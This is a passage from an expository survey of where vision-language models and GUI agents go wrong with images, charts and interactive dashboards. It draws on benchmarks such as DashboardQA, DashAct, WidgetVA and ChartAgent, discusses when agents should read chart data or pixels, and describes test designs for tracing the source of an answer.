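Information can also get lost while a model writes out its reasoning. For each new token, a transformer divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. On five perception benchmarks, the reasoning models contradicted the image more often. They also gave less attention to image tokens, and less still when the researchers made them reason longer.

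The eight models differ from the originals in training as well as answer length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The researchers came closer in a second experiment, where they shifted the internal vectors of the same models to make them reason more or less. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on perception first rose and then fell, and models with empty reasoning also did worse. A moderate amount of reasoning therefore helped, even on questions about what is visible.

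Later studies disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer both directly and after reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6% at finding described objects and 4.8% at counting, but raised it by 6.1% in mathematics. The models also mentioned rechecking the image less often as their reasoning went on. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that reasoning improved every model tested at every level of its visual benchmark, and that open models were close to chance without reasoning.

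Researchers agree more widely that attention to the image falls as a model generates its response. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) marked the parts of 900 images that contain the evidence for the answer. In three open reasoning models, attention to those parts dropped by 53 to 91% between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer.

Some of the drop in attention to the image comes simply from the growing number of text tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the image would get 91%. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 48%, even though each image token would still get as much attention as each text token.

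Low attention to the image also does no harm if the model has already extracted the relevant information. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens in eight open models. They then deleted all the image tokens partway through the reasoning, which removed up to 59% of the input with very little loss of accuracy. By that point, the useful information must have been in the written reasoning or in the vectors of other tokens. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that measurements of direct attention miss information that has already moved into other tokens.

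Raghu and Pandev's results suggest that confident answers given with little attention to the image are risky on tasks that require going back to the picture, but harmless on symbolic tasks. However, using this pattern to reject doubtful answers lowered the error rate among the remaining answers by at most 1.9 percentage points.

Increasing a model's attention to the image does not reliably fix grounding failures on charts. When Kawakatsu and colleagues sharpened Qwen3.5 9B's attention to the image tokens by a factor of 1.5, the gap between control and conflict items stopped being significant, but only because the model got worse at the control items. Letting Qwen3.8 27B reason for up to 24,000 tokens did not eliminate its gap either.

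Some chart errors happen after the model has written down the right numbers. *MM-OPD* (2026) describes a question about a radial bar chart, where the bars run in circles. The model listed all the relevant values but matched the wrong one to the category in question, then calculated correctly from it. Checking the image again might have corrected the match.

### Where each kind of error starts

Perception errors can start in the image encoder or in the language model. If resizing has merged two thin lines into one, no later stage can separate them. But the small models in BlindTest misjudged overlaps that their encoders had recorded. If Veikherman and colleagues' bounds hold, missing information explains at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors on photographs and at most 39% of Qwen's.

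The evidence suggests that binding errors arise mainly in the language model, because at least part of the matching happens there when it succeeds. The evidence is less conclusive for contour plots, where a better encoder might make the link between a number and its line easier to use.

Source errors are the clearest case, and they can sometimes be located without access to the vectors. In the usual design, the encoder processes the image without the text, so its output stays the same when page structure is added to a screenshot. If a model reads a value correctly from the screenshot alone but gives a false value once the structure is added, the error must start after the encoder. The deletion experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports this, since removing the false value from the structure corrected most of the model's errors on web text.

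The same argument applies to GPT-5.4's errors on false page structure if the model has a separate encoder. In a model without one, text before the image could affect how the model first processes the image.

For other errors in closed models, we can still only guess where the information is lost. For example, the magnified crop nearly solved the contour plots for GPT-6.1 Sol, but it could have helped the image encoder by enlarging the numbers or the language model by leaving fewer lines to match them to.

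## Why do agents fail on interactive dashboards?

On an interactive dashboard, an agent often has to act before the answer appears, whereas the charts and screenshots in most of the tests so far already contained it. Each action is another chance to make a mistake. In one dashboard test from August 2025, the best agent answered 39% of the questions correctly, and in a different test from September 2026, the best score was 52%. Some failures come from misreading, but stronger agents more often fail to work out the next action or lose track of what they have already done.

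### What a dashboard adds to a chart

A dashboard links several charts, tables and controls on one page. Choosing an entry in a filter redraws some or all of the charts. Clicking a row or bar in one view can restrict another to the matching data (cross-filtering). Exact values often appear only in a tooltip, a small box that opens while the pointer rests on a mark.

*TwinBI* (2026) describes a question about which department and product category had the highest growth in units sold from the third quarter to the fourth. The first screenshot does not contain the answer. To find it, the agent has to set a date filter, click "Marketing" in a table of departments to filter a scatter plot of categories, and then hover over the point for "Mobile". The agent in the test found the right chart but spent all 30 of its steps hovering. In June 2026, it ran out of steps on 40% of the questions, compared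 with 10% when it also received structured information about the dashboard.

### One question from start to finish

The first benchmark of this kind came from Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2025), in *DashboardQA*. They wrote 405 questions about 112 dashboards from Tableau Public, a site where people publish dashboards made with the Tableau software. One question asks whether houses have a higher average number of beds than apartments, hotels and hostels, and all property types together. The answer requires four views of the dashboard, which the agent brings up by choosing property types from a list. If the first screenshot shows all types together, the steps and possible errors are:

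| What the agent has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Read the average for all types | It misreads a digit (perception error) or takes a number that belongs to another measure (binding error) |
| Open the list of property types | It doesn't realise that the other averages are behind this control |
| Click "Houses" | It hits a neighbouring entry |
| Read the new average | It reads the old number before the page has redrawn and records it as the average for houses |
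| Do the same for the other two types | It forgets which ones it has done |
| Compare the four numbers | It mixes them up, or answers from the expectation that houses have more beds (source error) |

Kartha and colleagues found that their software sometimes took a screenshot before the page had finished updating. The agent can then read the screenshot correctly and still be wrong, because the screenshot shows the previous selection. This is a binding error over time, in which the agent attaches a correctly read value to the wrong view. The ticket dashboard had a similar problem, but with outdated page text instead of an outdated image.

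The question also has a yes-or-no answer, so an agent could get it right by guessing.

In the run that Kartha and colleagues show, GPT-4o planned the actions and a second model, Jedi-7B, located the click targets. The agent failed because it did not keep track of its progress. By step 9 it had everything it needed from the four views, but it kept revisiting them until it reached the 25-step limit.

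### DashboardQA's scores

The questions fall into five categories: factual, multiple-choice, hypothetical (such as extending a trend into the future), conversational, and questions that require two or more dashboards. In the conference version of March 2026, Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2026) group them into 292 tasks, because each conversation contains several questions. These are the scores from August 2025:

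| Agent | Screenshots only | Screenshots and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 38.69% |
| GPT-4o | 11.50% | 22.94% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 22.69% | 18.50% |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 33.09% | not tested |

The paper's abstract compares Gemini's 38.69% with the OpenAI agent's 22.69%, but only Gemini had the accessibility tree. When both used only screenshots, the OpenAI agent scored almost twice as high as Gemini.

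GPT-4o's score nearly tripled when Jedi-7B, a model trained to locate click targets, chose where to click. Neither model had any page text, so much of GPT-4o's trouble with screenshots must have come from clicking in the wrong place. Even with this help, GPT-4o failed on two thirds of the tasks.

Kartha and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen cases in which Gemini or the GPT-4o and Jedi-7B pair had failed or run out of steps. They describe three patterns but do not report how often each occurred. First, agents lost track of their plans. Second, they misremembered information. When Gemini had to calculate how the availability of whole milk and shortening changed between 1990 and 2010, it misremembered which year it had used. Third, agents drew wrong conclusions from what was visible, for example in a chart with many lines. The step limit was also a common obstacle, which Gemini reached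 in 77 cases and the GPT-4o and Jedi-7B pair in 56.

The questions are not easy for people either. A second annotator checked the answers and agreed with the first on only about 75% of them, and the team revised the rest.

### Choosing the action and hitting the target

*DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, separates these causes by testing the same steps several times with increasing amounts of help. It has 348 questions about 142 dashboards, with a correct series of actions recorded for each. The agents received only screenshots and had 20 turns. In September 2026, Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 51.7% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47.7%, and GPT-5 answered 14.1%.

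These scores are not directly comparable with those from DashboardQA. The new questions need fewer key actions, an average of 2.15 compared with 3.99 for the DashboardQA questions that the same researchers annotated, but the new dashboards are more crowded.

When an agent missed a key action, the researchers gave it the correct history and screenshot and asked for the next action. If it failed again, they told it what to click and asked only for the location. If that failed too, they helped it find the right part of the dashboard, for example by masking everything else. The results for two of the models were:

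| The least help with which the agent got the missed action right | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct history and screenshot | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| A description of the target | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| Help finding the right part of the dashboard | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| None of these | 18.2% | 21.3% |

(The last figure for Gemini and the third for GUI-Owl are what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.)

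Gemini could therefore find the target without visual help for about 65% of the actions it had missed. In those cases, its main difficulty was reaching the right view or choosing what to do. This figure is approximate because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, and an agent that takes a valid but different route is also counted as missing the recorded actions.

Agents still have trouble clicking on the chart itself. On full screenshots, Gemini hit 90.3% of controls, such as menus and buttons, but only 64.7% of chart marks. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 94.4% of controls and 53.4% of marks. Adjusting for target size did not close the gap. These misses matter for tooltips, which open only when the pointer is on the right mark. In some live runs, Gemini recovered by hovering near a mark, reading the tooltip and moving the pointer.

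GPT-5's low score is probably due more to inaccurate coordinates than to misunderstanding dashboards. When it had to choose the next action, it pointed to the correct view 61.8% of the time but hit the target only 8.1% of the time.

Agents can get better at operating a dashboard without answering many more questions correctly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to plan and locate actions on dashboards, then compared it with the original on 35 tasks. The trained version carried out 51.2% of key actions, up from 14.0%, but answered only three tasks correctly (8.6%), up from two (5.7%). In other runs, agents completed every key action but then failed to combine values from different views or got the final calculation wrong.

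### Removing the need to click

*WidgetVA* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has agents operate each chart, or "widget", with named commands such as filter, sort and zoom, so they don't have to locate where to click. After every command, the agent receives the redrawn chart and a text description of its state. It can also request summaries or the underlying data as text, so the test does not measure vision alone.

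The benchmark, published in September 2026, has 516 tasks with one chart and 608 with two to six linked charts. The researchers tested three models in four conditions, with up to 16 turns per task:

- **No tools:** the model gets the question and the first view.
- **Direct tools:** it also gets a plain list of commands.
- **Widget abstraction:** it gets the same commands, organised by chart together with each chart's current state.
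- **Widget abstraction and workflows:** it also gets written procedures for common kinds of analysis.

Each run receives three scores out of 100. The answer score compares the final response with the expected answer. The trace score measures how many of the steps in a human reference solution the agent carried out in the same order, with no penalty for extra steps. The state score is the share of required conditions that the final view meets, such as having the right filter in place, regardless of the steps the agent took.

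These are the average answer scores:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna, one chart | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Gemini 3.6 Flash, one chart | Gemini 3.6 Flash, several | Qwen3-VL-30B, one chart | Qwen3-VL-30B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 39.2 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| Direct tools | 61.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 37.6 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Widget abstraction | 67.7 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
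| With workflows | 72.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

When a dashboard had several charts, giving agents a plain list of commands hardly helped. Organising the same commands by chart raised the answer score by an average of 5.8 points, the trace score by 15.1 and the state score by 23.1. The agents could already carry out these steps, but apparently needed a clearer account of what each chart showed and how the charts affected one another.

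Two people who did a tenth of the tasks averaged 74.8 with one chart and 57.1 with several linked charts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than they did on linked charts. However, two people are too few to establish a human baseline, and the agents could request exact summaries, while the people often read values from the display.

### The right view and the wrong answer

The separate scores are most informative when broken down by how much the task specifies. These are GPT-5.6 Luna's results on linked charts with all the help:

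| What the task specifies | Answer | Trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to find and the steps to take | 88.8 | 67.6 | 90.1 |
| Only what to find | 81.6 | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| Only the steps to take | 36.9 | 71.6 | 88.2 |
| Neither | 35.3 | 34.7 | 36.1 |

When the task specified only what to find, the model usually answered correctly without ending at the expected view. It may have used another route, but it also scored 61.8 on these tasks without tools, so many of them could be answered from the first view or by guessing. Scoring only the answers would have overstated how often the agent explored successfully.

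When the task specified only the steps, the model usually reached the expected view but scored poorly on the answer. This is partly because these tasks ask for any noteworthy pattern, and answers are scored on whether they match a reference list of findings. The two people scored only 26.3, so a low score does not necessarily mean the agent misread the charts.

Chen and colleagues also counted episodes in which the agent brought up the right evidence but answered wrongly, defined as trace and state scores of at least 60 and an answer score below 50. When agents received all the help, these made up 3.8% of all episodes for GPT, 13.5% for Gemini and 16.8% for Qwen. The rates are higher among only the episodes with the right evidence. GPT's figure is surprisingly low given its averages on the tasks that specified only the steps. The count may have left out some of the open-ended tasks.

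In one of these episodes, GPT had to rank a few categories. It filtered the right ones, sorted the bars, highlighted the leading candidates and compared them. It got perfect trace and state scores but answered "West" instead of "East", which should have been easy to read from the sorted bars. GPT may have misread a label, matched a label to the wrong bar or made a slip in writing the answer, but the episode alone is not enough to tell which.

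Other agents never obtained the right evidence. All three scores were below 50 in 6.5% of episodes for GPT, 9.5% for Gemini and 17.0% for Qwen. Several tasks, for example, required selecting a region of a scatter plot, but the models only filtered by category and answered from the wrong set of points.

An agent can also keep looking for evidence after it has enough to answer. In one task, Qwen selected the correct region but requested the same summary 13 times, which used up its turns. It then answered "Male" without giving the comparison the question asked for (36 records for men and 8 for women).

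### Seeing, planning and clicking in other software

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, June 2026) divides the failures of GUI agents into four types. The researchers used a language model to label the failures of GPT-5.4 mini, mainly on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. They also tested whether past examples would help, first as full screenshots and then as small crops of the relevant area. The crops were chosen to match the current step and came with examples of how to recover from mistakes.

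| Failure type | No examples | Full screenshots | Selected crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure: misunderstands the goal or the next step | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding: misreads what the screen shows | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness: misses a command behind a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error: chooses the right target but misses it | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |
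| **Tasks completed** | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

The rates add up to far more than 100% because one failed task can have several labels, about 2.5 on average without examples. They don't show which problem was decisive. The crops more than halved the rate of visual misunderstandings but raised the share of completed tasks by only 9 percentage points. If the labels are accurate, many tasks on which the agent no longer misread the screen still failed for other reasons.

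The mix of failures also depends on the software. On 50 tasks from WebForge, a benchmark of web pages with many small targets, missed clicks were the most common failure at 70.0%, while hidden operations accounted for 8.0%. Dashboards can have both problems. In DashAct, one agent kept searching the visible page for a filter because it failed to infer that it first had to open the filter panel. When told to click the panel's button, the agent located it correctly.

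Agents sometimes recover from misclicks. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on materials-science software in September 2026, and the best one completed 25% of the tasks that required a graphical interface. Another model, Doubao-seed-1-8, failed 76% of these tasks. About 30% of the Doubao runs that the researchers inspected contained at least one misclick, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, so misclicks may have ruined about 15% of the inspected runs. If those runs were typical, misclicks explain at most about a fifth of the model's failures.

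Errors that the agent did not correct could waste many steps. In one task, it had to arrange two spectra for comparison but repeatedly clicked the wrong icon among similar-looking ones in the toolbar. By step 40, it had opened 19 data grids and still had not selected both spectra.

Missing knowledge caused more failures in some programs. For JADE, which analyses X-ray diffraction data, the prompt normally included hints, such as to close the dialog open at the start because it accepted only reference patterns. Without such hints, Doubao-seed-1-8 completed one of 20 tasks instead of five. The program looked the same in both conditions, so the difference came from knowing how to use it.

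Seeing and planning can also fail together. In another run, the agent noticed a highlighted tab and declared the task complete after six steps, even though the program highlights that tab by default and the canvas was still empty.

### Complex visual files

The most recent large test of agents on visual work is the *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind built and Artificial Analysis runs. It has 200 private tasks from ten industries. Agents receive files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produce reports, spreadsheets, slides or marked-up images. On 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%.

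The score is the weighted share of demanding criteria that the finished work meets, so 57% does not mean that the model read 57% of the drawings correctly. Each task has about 70 criteria, including easier ones that do not count towards this score. Agents can run code, search the web and open images over up to 250 turns, and another model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the result. An agent can lose points by misreading a dimension on a drawing, but also by lacking professional knowledge, miscalculating or leaving something out of the report.

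Artificial Analysis notes that the tasks require the visual files, but this does not show how many of the lost points come from misreading them. Repeating the tasks with an accurate written description of every relevant detail in the files would give an estimate. If Claude Fable 5.2 still scored close to 57%, misreading the files would account for few of its lost points.

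## When should an agent read the chart's data instead of its pixels?

Whether an agent should read a chart's data or its pixels depends on the question, even for the same chart. When a user asks for a value, an agent that can open the data behind the dashboard can read it exactly, without hovering over marks or estimating the heights of bars. The agent needs the pixels for questions about how the chart looks on someone's screen, because the data don't show that.

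### Two questions about one chart

Suppose a bar chart shows the average number of hours each support team takes to close a ticket. Billing takes 41.2 hours and Returns takes 41.5. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 50 over 200 pixels, so each hour is 4 pixels.

A user asks whether Billing or Returns takes longer. Billing's bar is 164.8 pixels high and Returns' bar is 166, a difference of 1.2 pixels. If the chart is part of a 4K screenshot that is shrunk from 3840 to 1456 pixels wide before it reaches the model, the difference falls to 0.46 pixels. It could then show up only as a slightly different shade along the top edge of one bar. An agent with the data only has to compare 41.2 with 41.5.

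The user then asks whether the legend covers any of the bars. The legend is an opaque box, 40 pixels high, in the top right corner of the plot, and Returns is the last bar on the right. The box's lower edge is at a height of 160 pixels, so it hides the top 6 pixels of the Returns bar. A table of averages doesn't show this overlap. The chart's specification may give the legend's corner, but the height of the box depends on the font. If the user's computer substitutes a smaller font and the box is only 30 pixels high, it ends 4 pixels above the bar and covers nothing.

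The legend also complicates the first question, because on screen the Returns bar seems to stop at 160 pixels, or 40 hours, which is below Billing. An agent that reads the picture perfectly would therefore name the wrong team. If it read only the data, it would name the right team but wouldn't notice that the chart appears to show a different answer.

### What the data leave out

Other display faults also don't show up in a table. A label may be complete in the data but cut off on the screen. A hundred tickets with identical coordinates take up a hundred rows but appear as a single dot in a scatter plot. If a wall display freezes at 38 open tickets while the count in the database rises to 41, querying the database won't reveal the fault.

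A misleading axis causes a similar problem. If the designer starts the axis at 40 instead of 0, Billing's bar covers only 1.2 hours and Returns' bar covers 1.5. Returns then looks 25% taller, although its value is only 0.7% higher. The specification includes the axis range if the designer set it by hand, but the table never does.

Agents that draw pictures in code have the same limit. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes asking Gemini 4 Neon for a poster in SVG, an image format made of drawing instructions. He used Google's AI Studio, which doesn't render SVG files, so the model couldn't see what it had drawn. Some of the text didn't fit the rounded shape behind it, and Willison had to send the model images of the faults before it could fix them.

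An agent can also read the wrong data. If a dashboard is filtered to November, a spreadsheet of the whole year's tickets gives the wrong average. Text from the page can be out of date or false, and many models answer from it even when they can read a screenshot that contradicts it. For some questions, even correct numbers can be less useful than the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues found this when they gave models exact coordinates and asked about the overall pattern in a crowded scatter plot.

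### Querying a redrawn chart

Lu and colleagues (April 2026) made the most direct attempt to give agents a chart's specification. One of their tools returns the full specification of a Plotly chart, including every data value. Others let the agent change the view by zooming in, clicking a legend entry to hide a line, or selecting the points in a region.

They tested these tools on iPlotBench, a set of 500 generated charts with 6,706 yes-or-no questions. The questions ask which series has the highest, lowest or median value, whether one series is less than another, and whether two lines cross. Half the answers for each chart are "yes", so guessing would get 50%. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5:

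| Chart type | No tools | View tools | Specification tool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 70.1% | 70.3% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Line with dots | 71.6% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Vertical bar | 79.9% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| Horizontal bar | 83.5% | 83.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Pie | 89.9% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All | 77.8% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 80.6% |

Having both kinds of tool raised overall accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. The specification tool alone worked best for bar and pie charts. Line charts benefited more from the combination, probably because their lines cross and run close together.

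The abstract mentions a larger gain of 6.7% on overlapping shapes. This matches the result for questions about how lines relate to each other, such as whether they cross, on the charts that the agent had redrawn well. Accuracy on these questions rose from 73.8% without tools to 80.5% with both the view tools and the specification tool. The view tools alone reached 80.4%, but the specification tool alone reached only 75.7%. The coordinates of two lines determine whether they cross, but the model has to work that out from long lists of numbers.

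The exact lookup did no better than this because it returned data from each agent's own copy of the chart. Lu and colleagues deliberately withheld the original specification, so each agent received only a picture and had to redraw it in Plotly before using the specification tool. If an agent misreads Billing's bar as 42 hours when it redraws the chart, the tool later returns exactly 42, repeating the error, and the agent concludes that Billing takes longer than Returns.

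The copies were good, but not accurate enough to reliably tell the two bars in the example apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their data scored 0.88 without tools and 0.90 with the specification tool. If all the errors were the same size, a score of 0.90 would mean that the copied values were off by about 2% of the chart's range, while the two bars differ by only 0.6% of their chart's range.

Even in the setting without tools, the agent had more than pixels to work from. It answered the questions in the same session in which it had redrawn the chart, so its context already contained all the numbers it had written. The specification tool mostly showed it those numbers again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent gains from the real data. Giving some agents the original specification would measure that directly.

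Stronger models gained less from the tools. Four Qwen models scored 94.8 to 97.1% without tools, well above Claude Haiku 4.5's best result. The tools raised the accuracy of the two largest by less than 1 percentage point and lowered that of the smallest, Qwen3-VL-30B, from 94.8% to 87.0%. This model also copied the charts much less accurately with the tools. Lu and colleagues suggest that the tools' main benefit for the best models is a record of the evidence behind each answer. If that evidence comes from a redrawn chart, though, the record shows only that the answer matches the copy.

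The tools make more sense when the agent draws the chart from a dataset, because the specification then contains the real values. Lu and colleagues had 12 researchers explore 3.86 million New York taxi rides with two agents, one with the tools and one that only looked at the charts. Without knowing which was which, 11 of the 12 preferred the agent with the tools. Participants rated their preferred agent 4.5 out of 5 for citing correct numbers and 3.4 for finding patterns they had missed. These ratings are opinions, since the study did not check how often either agent's numbers were right.

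The tools also let a user point to part of a chart instead of describing it. In one session, a user clicked on three drops in a chart of Meta's share price and asked the agent to investigate. The agent looked up the clicks, got the exact dates and prices, and searched the web for the causes.

### Measuring the picture

Often an agent has no data to read, because the chart is in a PDF or someone pasted it into a chat. It can still do better than estimating by eye if it measures the image. *ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at J.P. Morgan that does this with GPT-4o and visual tools.

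The system first checks whether the chart has printed values. If so, GPT-4o answers directly. If there are none and the question asks for a number, GPT-4o chooses a tool, runs it and inspects the result, for up to 15 rounds. The tools can find the legend, locate the marks on an axis, isolate a bar or separate the slices of a pie. For a ring chart, a tool can count the pixels in each segment. If the blue segment covers 6,200 of the ring's 20,000 pixels, its share is 31%.

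Each tool also returns a marked-up image so GPT-4o can check the result, for example whether the outline follows the right bar. GPT-4o rejected a tool's output in half of 30 sampled runs, and then recovered about 70% of the time.

On charts without printed values in ChartBench, a collection with 42 chart subtypes, the system answered 60.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o alone got 36.2%, and the next best model, Qwen2-VL, got 43.5%. The gain varied greatly with the type of chart:

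| Chart without printed values | GPT-4o alone | With the measuring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 32% | 94% |
| Horizontal box plot | 20% | 89% |
| Stacked horizontal bars | 10% | 82% |
| Several lines | 37% | 63% |
| Overlapping areas | 21% | 30% |
| Filled radar chart | 20% | 20% |
| Stacked 3D bars | 6% | 6% |

The tools helped most where the answer is a length or an area that software can isolate. They are weak on slanted 3D axes and circular scales. Scores with and without the tools are identical on all three kinds of radar chart and both kinds of 3D bar chart, which suggests that the system used GPT-4o's own answer for those charts.

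The gain was also much smaller on a second benchmark, ChartX, where the system scored 44.2% on charts without printed values and GPT-4o alone scored 39.4%.

On numerical questions about charts without printed values, ChartAgent beat a version with no tools by 38.8 points and a version with general image tools, such as cropping and zooming, by 37.8, so the general tools added only 1 point. Cropping did help GPT-6.1 Sol match labels to lines on contour plots, but reading a ring chart requires a measurement, which enlarging the image does not provide.

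GPT-4o is an old model, but the same study also compared the system with newer models on a fresh set of charts, and the system beat GPT-5 by about 10 points. Models can now write their own measuring code, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it roughly doubled its score on Chartography, so a separate library of chart tools is probably less necessary.

Better tools won't remove all the limits of measurement. ChartBench accepts answers within 5% of the true value. For Billing's 41.2 hours, anything from 39.2 to 43.2 would pass, which is too wide a range to show which of the two teams takes longer. Srishankar and colleagues also list legends that cover important parts of a chart as a cause of failure. A tool that measures the Returns bar up to the edge of the legend gets 40 hours, however precisely it counts pixels.

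### Images with no data behind them

For some images, no data file exists. A photograph of a laboratory gel is itself the measurement, so a scientist has to read it. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about such images and about plots and diagrams that biologists use at work. Specialists wrote the questions, and others answered them independently, taking 16 minutes on average.

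In August 2026, the researchers gave models only the images and the questions. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, and no model got more than 17% of the questions right in all three attempts. A language model attributed 83 to 93% of the failures, depending on the model tested, to errors in reading or interpreting the image. Miscounting was the most common problem. Wrong scientific principles accounted for at most 6.4% of failures.

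The top score of 64% in VIALS-AA, which Artificial Analysis built from the same questions, is also for all three attempts. The tools that VIALS-AA lets models use probably explain part of the improvement, but the models were also newer. Running the August models with the tools, or the November models without them, would show how much each contributed.

More intelligent models generally made fewer tool calls. Like the similar scores of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, this suggests that more inspection does not reliably help. It does not show that inspection is harmful, because a model may inspect an image more when the question is hard for it.

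One question about the approximate weight of a protein shows how inspection can fail. The protein appears as a faint spot on a gel, marked with an arrow and a printed "22". The spot's height on the image corresponds to the protein's weight in kilodaltons (kDa), and the correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

| Model | Turns | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image once and looked at it | 40–50 kDa |
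| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured the scale and calculated the weight | 40–50 kDa |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Viewed 20 images with grids and guide lines | 50–70 kDa |

Claude's measurements explain the difference. The centre of the spot corresponds to 48.7 kDa, and the centre of the printed "22", 13 pixels higher, corresponds to about 53. Grok seems to have measured from the label and its arrow instead of the spot. Adding guide lines would not correct this binding error while they were attached to the wrong object.

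Artificial Analysis also considers models without native vision, which can process an image only through code. This is difficult with the gel because the program must first distinguish a faint spot from the label and arrow beside it. Once the spot's pixel row is known, a few lines of code can calculate its weight without vision.

Models can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts, but Kimi got only 45% right all three times, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A user who asks once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again, whereas looking up a value in the same data file gives the same number every time.

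### Choosing the source by the question

An agent should use the data for questions about the quantities that a chart represents, and the image for questions about what is on the screen. Applied to the ticket chart, the rule works out like this:

| Question | Source |
|---|---|
| Which team takes longer to close a ticket? | Current data, with the dashboard's filters applied |
| Does the legend cover a bar? | A fresh screenshot of the user's own screen |
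| What is the value of a bar in a chart without available data? | Measurements of the image, reported as an estimate |
| Does the chart give a fair impression of the numbers? | Both, compared with each other |

Values that the agent copied from the picture belong with the measurements in the third row and do not count as data under this rule, because they can be no more reliable than the agent's reading of the image.

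Many questions don't fit into one row. A user who asks "what does the chart show for Returns?" may want the value or may want to know what a colleague will see in a meeting. Checking both the data and the pixels takes an extra step, but it lets the agent report a disagreement instead of picking one source without telling the user. The agent could answer that Returns takes 41.5 hours, slightly longer than Billing, but that the legend hides the top of its bar and makes it look shorter.

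## How can a tester find out where an answer came from?

A tester can find out where an agent's answer came from by changing one possible source, keeping the others fixed, and asking the same question again. This works on closed models too, because the tester only has to control what the agent receives. The agent's explanation and tool-call log are easier to collect, but either can make an ungrounded answer look grounded.

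### Six test designs

| Test | What it shows | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Which questions the agent can answer without it | Whether the agent uses the image when it has one | The agent's input |
| Remove printed values | How well the model judges bars and lines | Whether some errors come from the edit itself | The chart's code or an image editor |
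| Change one channel, such as the page text | Which source the answer follows in a conflict | How often the sources conflict in real use | Screenshot and page text, separately |
| Move a label | Whether the model matches labels by distance | Where in the model the error starts | The chart's drawing code |
| Alter the data | Whether the answer changes with the chart | Whether a wrong answer is a misreading or an expectation | The data and the drawing code |
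| Score the steps | Whether the agent reached a view with the answer | Whether it read that view correctly | A log of actions and a reference solution |

The last test takes the most preparation, because every task needs a reference solution, as in the WidgetVA benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

Editing a screenshot can itself cause errors, for example by leaving visible traces. But when Zhang and colleagues redrew the original value in their screenshots, the models still answered correctly every time.

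When an answer could have come from several sources, a tester can put a different number in each. On the ticket dashboard, the screenshot could show 41, the stored page text 38, the table 35 rows and the agent's note 33. The agent's answer to a single question then usually identifies the source. The best outcome would be for the agent to notice the disagreement and report it instead.

### An invented audit

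Suppose a tester asks an agent 100 questions about a dashboard. The agent answers 92 correctly when it has the screenshots and accurate page text, and 70 correctly when it has only the page text. The mirage score is 70/92 = 0.76.

The tester then supplies only the screenshots, and the agent reads 90 of the values correctly. For those 90, the tester adds page text with a planted false value, and the agent gives the false value 45 times. The Perception-Fusion Gap is 45/90 = 0.50.

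The first figure depends on the questions as much as on the agent. It shows that the agent could get most of its score without the screenshots, but the agent may still have read all 92 answers from the screen. If the tester replaced the 70 easy questions with ones about colours and overlaps, the same agent's mirage score would fall sharply.

The second figure measures what the agent does when it can read the screen but two sources disagree. Changing the prompt could lower this figure, as it did for GPT-5.4, without affecting the first figure much, because the page text in the first test is accurate.

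Neither figure measures how often the agent makes errors in ordinary use. If the page text is out of date for 2% of real questions and the agent follows it half the time, this preference causes errors on about 1% of questions.

### Looking for guesses inside the model

These tests show how an agent behaves over many questions. It is harder to tell whether the agent used the image for a particular answer, because a lucky guess and a correct reading look the same. *Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to distinguish them by training linear probes on a model's internal vectors.

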